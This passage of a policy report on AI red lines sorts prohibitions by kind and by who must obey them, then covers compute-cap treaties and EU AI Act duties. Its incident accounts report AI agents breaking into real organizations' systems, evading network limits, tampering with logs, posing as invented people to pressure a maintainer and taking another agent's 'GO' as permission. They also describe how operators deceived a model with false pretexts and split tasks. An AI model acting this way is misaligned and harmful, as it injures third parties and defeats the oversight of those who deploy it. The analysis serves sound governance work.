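| The user set a lawful goal | A user asks for a competitor's prices, and the agent breaks in to get them | No | Yes | Yes |
| The operator's setup invited it | A tester tells an agent to attack a practice network but leaves it online, and it attacks a real company | Only if the tester knew | Yes | Disputed |
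| A third party planted the instruction | A web page contains hidden text that tells agents to break in, and one obeys | Yes, by whoever wrote the text | Yes | Depends on whether a stranger's request counts |
| Nobody asked | An agent breaks in to get more computing power for itself | No | Yes | Yes |

### People who gave the orders

The clearest real case of an instructed attack is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

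The group chose the targets and built the software that directed the agent. The agent then did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The group broke any ban on using AI for cyberattacks, however little of the work its members did themselves. The agent broke a broad behavior ban, which applies even when operators want the forbidden act, but not a narrow one that covers only acts they don't want.

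However, the operators falsely told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company testing defenses, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. If the thirty organizations really had hired such a company, the same acts would have been lawful and would have broken none of these bans. Whether the acts were forbidden depended on the targets' permission, which the model probably had no way to check.

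### A lawful task and a forbidden shortcut

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

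Researching medical spending is a lawful purpose, so nobody broke a use ban. The agent broke a behavior ban on either definition, since nobody had asked for the intrusion. OpenAI has described the case in terms of both behavior and use. In a statement in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), it said that its models "took actions we did not intend". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that agents can be "used in an accidental way", though an ordinary use ban doesn't cover accidents.

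The answer would have been different if an OpenAI employee had told the agent to get the unpublished figures by any means. That employee might then have broken a use ban, and the company could have called the intrusion misuse rather than behavior. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating the model, so the company was developer, operator and user, with no outside customer to blame.

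### Tests that invited an attack

Anthropic found a harder case when it reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

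Anthropic did not break a use ban, because its purpose was to test its models and it did not know they could reach anyone. The models broke a broad behavior ban in all six runs. Whether they broke a narrow one is debatable, since Anthropic had asked for an attack, though not on these organizations. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That is a judgment about its own product, and the three models involved behaved differently:

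- Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In each, its written reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, and it continued.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

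Opus 4.7 comes closest to breaking a narrow ban. Anthropic had asked it to attack a simulation, and once it recognized that it was dealing with a real company, that request no longer covered its actions. The unreleased model stayed within its instructions as far as it understood them. An investigator applying a narrow ban may therefore have to work out what a model had recognized and when.

Whether the attacks count as a use could depend on whether they were foreseeable. If Anthropic had known that the machines were online and run the tests anyway, it would have knowingly directed attacks at whatever the models could reach. The test setup clearly contributed to the attacks. In another of Irregular's tests, one of OpenAI's models attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target, according to an OpenAI post that the blogger Willison (2026) quotes.

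AISI, by contrast, deliberately let its agents use the internet so they could download tools. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one long effort by a single agent, so 19 overstates the number of separate incidents.

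That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. AISI had a legitimate purpose, so AISI did not break a use ban.

The agent broke a behavior ban under either definition, but which ban it broke depends on the wording. A rule against breaking into computers might not cover an attack that failed. The World Economic Forum council's red line against impersonating a human would still apply, because the agent crossed it as soon as it posed as a person.

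The strongest excuse AISI gives for the agents is that, in some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe no solution existed within the rules. If that had happened in every run, the case would look more like Anthropic's, where the setup invited the act. But in other runs, agents had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside the challenge.

### Agents that took instructions from other agents

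OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test that required them to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had denied them internet access and had not allowed them to communicate, but they got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Independent investigators from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

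OpenAI did not break a use ban, and it describes the attack as one "that no human directed". The agents broke a behavior ban under either definition. The test had asked them to attack software, but OpenAI's network restrictions made it much harder to argue that the request covered outside companies.

Whether a forbidden act is a use or a behavior can depend on who gave the instruction. In one exchange, an agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover an outside service and that it should not do unauthorized harm there. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. If an OpenAI manager had posted the message, the manager would have broken a use ban, and a narrow behavior ban would no longer have covered the attack. Neither a manager nor another agent could have given permission on behalf of Hugging Face.

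This case is also the closest of these to a planted instruction, which researchers call a prompt injection when somebody hides it in material an agent will read. Usually the person who planted the instruction has broken a use ban, but here another agent sent it. During AISI's tests, an agent likewise tried to plant malicious instructions for other AI systems to find. It also left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts it had set up.

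The attack was partly foreseeable. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Testing resumed after an outage in early July, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the message board was. Even if they had known, a use ban that covered only deliberate attacks would not have applied, though one that also covered recklessness might have.

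No disclosed incident fits the bottom row of the table exactly, because the agents always started from a task that a person had set. AISI and Anthropic both concluded that their agents were trying to complete the assigned task. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack came closest to having an unprompted aim when they stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials for the group. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, an incident OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Taking over the site would breach either kind of behavior ban unless somebody had asked the agents to do it.

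### What each definition misses

The narrow definition does not cover acts that someone asked the agent to do. Under it, the 2025 spying campaign involved no forbidden behavior, although an AI system did most of the work. Only the operators broke a rule, and their victims may be unable to take a state-sponsored group to court. The definition also gives a developer a reason to argue that the agent's instructions covered whatever it did.

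The phrase "nobody asked" is also ambiguous. Information Age describes "misalignment" as actions that an AI system's users did not intend. That includes an agent obeying hidden text on a web page, because its user did not want this. A behavior ban that covered only acts nobody at all had requested would not apply to that agent, because whoever wrote the hidden text requested the act. If the ban applied only to systems pursuing their own aims, it would cover hardly any of the 2026 incidents.

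These differences affect what governments find out. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving misalignment, which by definition exclude attacks its customers ordered. Australia plans to make companies report misaligned conduct as well as cyber incidents. But according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the government's statement doesn't define when a model is out of control. The duty to report cyber incidents might cover a break-in that a customer ordered, but illegal surveillance that a customer ordered might fall under neither duty.

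The broad definition closes these gaps but can cover too much. Security companies legitimately ask agents to break into their clients' networks, so a broad ban needs an exception for break-ins the client has permitted. It also puts a model that a hostile state has deceived in the same category as one that attacks without being asked, and the two problems need different solutions. Detecting dishonest customers would have helped in 2025, but not with the Medicare breach.

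*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* combines the two ideas. It describes unacceptable behaviors as the result of "design flaws", which suggests that nobody wanted them, but it also requires a system to refuse to cross red lines despite explicit instructions and jailbreaks. On that view, a model is also flawed if someone can deceive it into carrying out an attack. This position is coherent, but it requires a resistance to deception that people don't have either.

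### Forbidding the act, whoever wanted it

One solution is a rule that applies regardless of who wanted the act. It could say that no AI system may enter a computer, or try to, without the owner's permission. An investigator would then have to find out what the owner allowed, which is usually easier than finding out what a user intended or what a model understood. The break-ins described above would all breach this rule, but a security company could still use AI to test a client's network.

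Australia is considering something similar. A government review of the Medicare breach recommended a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that develop a model that engages in harmful activity and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. As described, the offense does not depend on whether anyone requested the activity. The agent broke no current Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a press report. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

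The most obvious objection is that the rule is unfair to a developer whose customer lied. A strict version would have put Anthropic in breach in 2025 because a foreign state's hackers deceived it. The Australian wording avoids this by requiring only reasonable steps, but a court must then decide what the company should have foreseen, one of the questions the rule was meant to avoid.

Permission can also be unclear. Anyone may request data from a public website, and OpenAI told the Australian authorities that its agent had used the Medicare portal's public interface, without an account or password. Lawmakers would have to specify when a request to a public site becomes an intrusion. Other red lines involve no owner who could give permission. Nobody can consent on behalf of the possible victims of a nerve agent, and a rule against self-replication "without human approval" again depends on who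 gave the order. A rule on the act therefore suits break-ins and surveillance better than it suits weapons advice or power-seeking.

Penalizing every accident during testing might also lead testers to run fewer tests or keep quiet about the results. AISI and Anthropic removed some safeguards to find out what the models could do, and both published what went wrong. The Australian plan is expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which seems a sensible compromise.

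### Keeping a record of who asked for what

Under a use ban or a narrow behavior ban, investigators have to know what instructions an agent received and from whom. Operators could keep a record of the task, every later instruction, its source and any approval. In the Hugging Face case, such a record would show that "GO" came from another agent. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents act against their developers' and users' intentions, and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones.

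Records are useful only if somebody reads them. Anthropic found its three incidents within a day of starting its review. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for almost two months, until it searched records of billions of runs. According to Information Age, OpenAI's wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few smaller companies could afford that.

Agents may also interfere with the evidence. METR and Redwood Research found that some of the agents at OpenAI had tried to tamper with logs. A record that agents can't alter would solve this problem, but it would contain only what people told the agent. In the 2025 campaign, it would have shown someone who claimed to work in security asking for a series of defensive tests. Anthropic identified the campaign from suspicious activity, which it investigated for ten days. Keeping full records of what customers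 ask also reduces their privacy.

### Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

A third approach is to give agents less authority. An operator could grant access only to the systems that a task requires and accept approvals only from named people. AISI now requires a justification for internet access in its tests instead of allowing it by default, and it is building monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action as it happens. It argues that containment should not depend on a model staying within its limits.

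OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, and to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. This training addresses a cause of the Hugging Face attack. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

These limits would also make bans easier to apply. If the operator has listed the systems an agent may enter, an investigator can compare the list with what the agent did instead of interpreting a vague request. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online at all if it had clearly explained which systems were part of the exercise.

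But limits can fail. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet, but got access through previously unknown flaws in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. Tight limits also make agents less useful, because people often give an agent a task without knowing which websites or files it will need. If the agent has to ask for approval every few minutes, its user may start approving everything. And limits do little to stop users who want the forbidden act. The spies in 2025 chose the targets and supplied the tools, so they would have granted their agent whatever authority it needed.

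## Should the inputs and the process of building AI be restricted instead?

Limits on what an agent may access apply only once the agent exists. Some researchers want governments to act earlier, by restricting the computing power (compute), data and research methods that developers need to build advanced AI. A regulator can count a developer's chips, or estimate how much arithmetic a training run will take, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

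Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would prefer to limit what trained models can do. They chose compute limits for their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, because, they say, nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A developer can therefore break a capability ban without knowing it, but can tell in advance whether a training run will exceed a compute limit.

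Nuclear treaties use the same approach. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, so countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that their nuclear materials serve peaceful purposes. Advanced AI chips are also hard to make. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine TSMC needs to make them. But the compute needed for a given AI capability falls quickly, while the amount of uranium in a bomb changes little from year to year, and a model can be copied, unlike a bomb.

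### A draft treaty built on compute limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. MIRI's draft, from November 2025, has more detailed rules and would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Most of its other articles exist to enforce that ban.

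| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Holding a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

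These limits are far below current practice. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26, a hundred times the proposed cap. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones near that scale. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, because its limits on warships made the naval powers scrap dozens of vessels.

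Each country would have 120 days to register its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to register anything. Under MIRI's assumptions, a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model without permission, but would take impractically long to reach the cap.

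The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers achieve more with the same compute. The restrictions cover research on more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. An international technical body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research.

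The United States and China would initially control the treaty's governing council, and either could veto a decision. Other countries would have an incentive to join because only members could buy AI chips freely. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes a similar bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives most countries access to nuclear power in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons.

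### Objections to the draft

MIRI concedes that governments lack the political will to adopt the treaty, so its *Summary* (2026) suggests reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would later notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The plan begins with a use ban, as chemical disarmament did in 1925. The promise alone would do little to reassure a rival, but it could give the two governments a reason to start exchanging information.

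Another objection is that countries outside the treaty would carry on developing AI. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. MIRI replies that a coalition could detect and deter such projects without worldwide membership if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. This is plausible while dangerous models need thousands of specialized chips, but less so if they come to need only a few.

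The treaty would also give governments considerable power over researchers, including the power to monitor where some of them work. MIRI argues that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a speculative danger.

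Limits on research are unpopular and also hard to define, because a cheaper way to train a medical model might also make a general model cheaper to train. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an account of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before it could reach the Supreme Court.

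Mistakes about compute could also have serious consequences under the draft. It would treat any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes. A government that secretly trained a large but harmless weather model might therefore face measures meant for threats to humanity. The governing council would review whether any use of force was necessary and proportionate, but only after the force had begun.

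The draft may also have come too late for some dangers. MIRI focused on training because it was not obvious that running the models of August 2025 could advance superintelligence. It warned that if someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when used, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be more intrusive. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks. A cap on new training would not remove Astra's abilities, or those of any model whose weights are already public.

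### How long a compute cap would last

A compute cap is useful only as long as dangerous capabilities need more compute than it allows. Suppose a government sets a cap at one tenth of the compute that a dangerous capability needs today. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, the cap stops working after t years, where r^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log r.

Estimates of r differ partly because they measure different things. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is about 3. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2 to 6 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in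 which a model learns from a large collection of data.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that algorithmic progress for modern models is about 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models of similar capability and found that the compute needed fell by 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. The researchers call this method "quite unreliable" because they had little data. The highest of the main estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into a useful product.

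| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 2025 estimate for modern models | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 times | 1 year |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 7 months |

The high figures may be exaggerated, because newer models can score better on tests if their developers trained them for those tests or the answers leaked into their training data. But Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in a discussion of MIRI's analysis that 3 is too low an estimate of the factor by which the compute needed to match an existing model falls each year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by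 almost a factor of ten. A regulator could reasonably expect a tenfold margin to last about a year, but would have to be ready to act sooner.

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could lower the thresholds as methods improved. Its head could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. If disagreement left a threshold unchanged for three years, the interval between the treaty's review conferences, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall 27-fold at the lowest rate in the table, and about 4,000-fold at MIRI's low estimate of a 16-fold fall each year.

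Lowering the cap also becomes harder as it approaches the power of ordinary equipment. If efficiency improved a hundredfold, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take 10^22, which 16 unregistered chips could perform in a week. Efficiency would improve that much in about 4.2 years if it tripled every year, 2.6 years if it rose sixfold every year, and 20 months if it rose 16-fold every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor consumer computers and thinks it would be wrong to do so.

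This is why the cap depends so much on the draft's research limits. The estimates describe a competitive industry that often publishes its methods, and a treaty might slow its progress. If research limits reduced the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.7 times, a tenfold margin would last a little over four years instead of two. But a single discovery could use up most of the margin. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh, according to an estimate that MIRI cites.

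### Compute spent when a model runs

A cap on training also does not limit the compute used to run a model. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times, so a model under the cap might match a larger one if it uses enough compute on each answer.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. If this tradeoff works equally well in reverse, a tenfold cut in training compute could be offset by using about 3 to 10 times more compute to run the model. A tenfold safety margin in a limit on training compute might then give no protection against someone who could pay more for each answer. The tradeoff probably has limits, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may not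 find it by thinking longer.

The same paper reports that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 per year depending on the test. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better ways of running models, but its training thresholds would not count the compute spent on running them. To close this gap, a government would have to limit or monitor how people use models that are legal to own, which would amount to a use restriction on everyone with enough chips.

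### Restricting data

A government could instead limit access to particular data. For example, it might let only approved laboratories download the genetic sequences and experimental results that would be most useful for making a virus more dangerous. This would be narrower than a compute cap, because a developer could still train a model of any size on other data.

Data controls would probably work best for new experimental results that few people have seen. They would do little about data that is already public, because nobody can recall the existing copies. Leaving dangerous examples out of training data is not always enough either, since fine-tuning partly undid the effect of filtering the data for Evo 2, a DNA model. Access controls would also burden vaccine researchers who need the same data.

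Many other dangers have no dataset that a government could restrict. Skill at cyberattacks, for instance, seems to come partly with general ability, and no obvious collection of documents makes a system resist shutdown.

Epoch AI thinks, however, that most efficiency gains might come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, a treaty that restricted only research on algorithms could miss the main reason that caps on training compute become less effective over time. MIRI's draft partly allows for this, because its list of approved methods for larger training runs would include ways of selecting and generating data.

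### Limiting automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research could make a compute cap fail much sooner. If they found better training methods faster than people do, the compute needed to reach a given capability could fall faster each year than any estimate in the table. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if software improvements alone could keep accelerating progress, a chip shortage would not prevent very powerful AI from arriving quickly.

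Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Compute came up as a possible limit on it in 11 interviews. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and the 25 were those who agreed out of 182 people invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

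The participants were divided over red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. This definition is looser than an absolute prohibition, so a strict ban may have had less support. Even supporters saw practical problems. One participant, who works on forecasting, said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that motivates it. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance, or thought a limit might be set so early that it did harm or so late that it didn't help.

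Almost all the participants favored transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. A government would need the reported information to enforce a limit, though a reporting requirement alone would not stop a dangerous project. Reporting would be especially important if companies kept their best research systems to themselves. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on this, half expected companies to do so and a fifth expected public release.

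The study is more useful for its arguments than for its percentages. Only 14% of the people invited took part, and some participants came through personal recommendations. One researcher, working alone, developed the categories for the answers, and a language model sorted the participants' positions for some of the results. The interviews took place before most of the incidents and safety pauses of 2026, which may have changed some participants' views.

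A process limit would restrict how a company organizes its research. It might require a person to approve each experiment, or cap the share of the company's compute that AI agents may direct. Either rule would apply inside the company, long before release. But people can end up approving experiments without scrutinizing them. One professor in the interviews expected companies to try to remove people "by all means" once people became the bottleneck.

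Regulators could also measure the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does this for AI that improves itself. One sign that a model has reached its Critical level is that the model cuts the time needed to develop a new generation to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and this pace continues for several months. Regulators using this measure would not have to decide how much of the work an AI system did, but they could confirm the acceleration only after it had lasted for months.

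### Is this a fourth kind of prohibition?

A company breaches an input or process restriction by how it builds a model, regardless of what the model can do, how it behaves or how people use it. If it trains a model with more operations than a compute cap allows, it breaks the cap even if the model has no forbidden ability, has not behaved in a prohibited way and has no malicious users. A company whose small model helps someone make a weapon may still comply with the cap. Lawyers and inspectors therefore have to treat these restrictions as a separate kind of rule.

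A cap on training compute usually has no purpose separate from the other prohibitions, because a large amount of computation is not a concern in itself. In MIRI's draft, the cap serves a ban on a capability, and the rule that unauthorized training counts as an attempt at superintelligence links the two directly. The cap works much like the lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspectors use to decide where to look but which do not define what a weapon is.

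Compute limits are much less useful for enforcing behavior and use prohibitions. An employer can use a small model to read workers' emotions, and a model well below any cap can still make up a libelous claim. A data restriction can also have a purpose of its own. The EU's ban on scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases protects people's privacy even if the system built from them never identifies anyone correctly.

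How strict a compute cap should be depends partly on whether it is a means or an end. A red line in the strict sense has no exceptions, but MIRI's draft would let the technical body authorize larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. Those exceptions make sense only if the cap is a means. They also bring back the problem the cap was supposed to avoid, because someone has to judge in advance whether a large medical model will be able to do anything else.

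## Who has to obey each kind of prohibition?

Many proposed red lines have an AI system as their subject. One line in the IDAIS Beijing statement, for example, begins "No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself". But an AI system cannot owe a legal duty. A court cannot fine it or send it to prison, and switching it off mainly affects the people who rely on it. Lawmakers who want to enforce a capability or behavior prohibition therefore have to rewrite it as a duty on a person, a company or a state.

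In the second half of their statement, the IDAIS scientists call on governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and on developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines. Countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met a common standard.

### Three rules rewritten as duties

The table rewrites one rule of each kind for everyone who might have to obey it.

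| Who | Capability: no AI may be able to give a non-expert substantial help with a biological weapon | Behavior: no AI may enter a computer without the owner's permission | Use: nobody may use AI for mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Build no such model in government laboratories, and stop companies from building one | Keep government agents out of other people's computers, and make companies do the same | Run no such program, and outlaw private ones |
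| Developer | Train no model that testers can get this help from | Release no agent without testing it for break-ins and adding safeguards | Sell no system for this purpose |
| Deployer | Offer no such model, and add no tools or data that would give a model the ability | Give the agent only the access it needs, monitor it and stop it if it strays | Do not run such a system |
| User | Do not retrain a model to restore the ability | Do not order a break-in, or set a task that you know requires one | Do not ask an AI system to track people on a large scale |

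An ordinary user has almost no way to break the capability rule. A developer of general image-recognition software may have little involvement in surveillance. The behavior rule is the hardest to assign because the developer, the deployer and the user can each make a break-in more or less likely.

Rewriting a rule can also weaken it. A single break-in violates the rule "no AI may enter a computer without the owner's permission", but a developer that tested its agent carefully could comply with its duty in the table even if the agent later broke in. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in Japan and Taiwan mostly work this way, so a company that takes the prescribed steps to reduce a harm has complied even if the harm occurs. A strict duty would make the developer answer for every break-in. That would protect victims better, but no developer could be sure of complying.

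### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties bind states, so a treaty on AI would need some way to reach the private companies that build the leading models. The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private parties by requiring each member to pass laws that forbid people on its territory to do anything the convention forbids states to do. Members must back the ban with criminal penalties and apply those penalties to their citizens abroad. The Biological Weapons Convention requires members to take whatever measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on their territory.

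A state does not automatically break a treaty when someone on its territory does something the treaty forbids. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a private act counts as the state's mainly if the state instructed, directed or controlled the person, or later adopted the act as its own. Support alone may not be enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this did not by itself make everything the rebels did an act of the United States.

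Anthropic attributed the 2025 spying campaign, which used its coding agent, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Whether China would be legally responsible depends on how closely officials directed the group. The OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal is an easier case. It would not count as an act of the United States because no American official asked for it.

States also have a duty of due diligence to make a reasonable effort to stop people from using their territory to harm other states. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. By the same reasoning, a government that learned that a company's AI agents were attacking foreign computers, and did nothing, might be in breach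 even if it had not directed the attacks.

This duty is vague, because nobody has settled what counts as reasonable supervision of an AI company. It could also reward governments for not asking what their companies are training, since they could then more easily claim that they didn't know. The registration that IDAIS proposes would make that much harder to claim.

Governments can also regulate foreign companies through access to their markets. The EU AI Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the new AI safety laws in California,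 New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. In practice, a state has little power over a company that publishes its weights and has no staff, property or customers there.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority. The Act's prohibitions use neither word. They only name forbidden acts, such as placing a banned system on the market. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* argues that they therefore bind anyone who commits one of these acts.

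The maximum fine depends on the duty and on who breaks it.

| Who | Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells or uses a system | A prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| A provider of a general-purpose model | Its own duties under the Act, such as assessing risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| An EU institution | A prohibited practice | €1.5 million |

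The first figure comes from *Chapter II*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, which notes that the prohibitions bind providers and deployers equally. The other two are in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. As a share of turnover, an employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions risks more than twice the fine that a developer risks for neglecting to assess whether its model could help with a weapon. The European Commission can fine model providers only for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission says its powers over providers of the most advanced models took effect on 2 August 2026.

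Private individuals are mostly outside these rules, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A student who makes a fake intimate image of a classmate at home is probably not a deployer, even though the ban on making such images seems at first to cover every user. National criminal law may still apply.

### When does a modifier become the provider?

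Many companies adapt a model that somebody else built. For high-risk systems, which the Act allows under strict conditions, the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways another company can become the provider. It can put its own name on the system, modify the system substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified in advance that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer might therefore avoid most of this work by adding a sentence to its terms.

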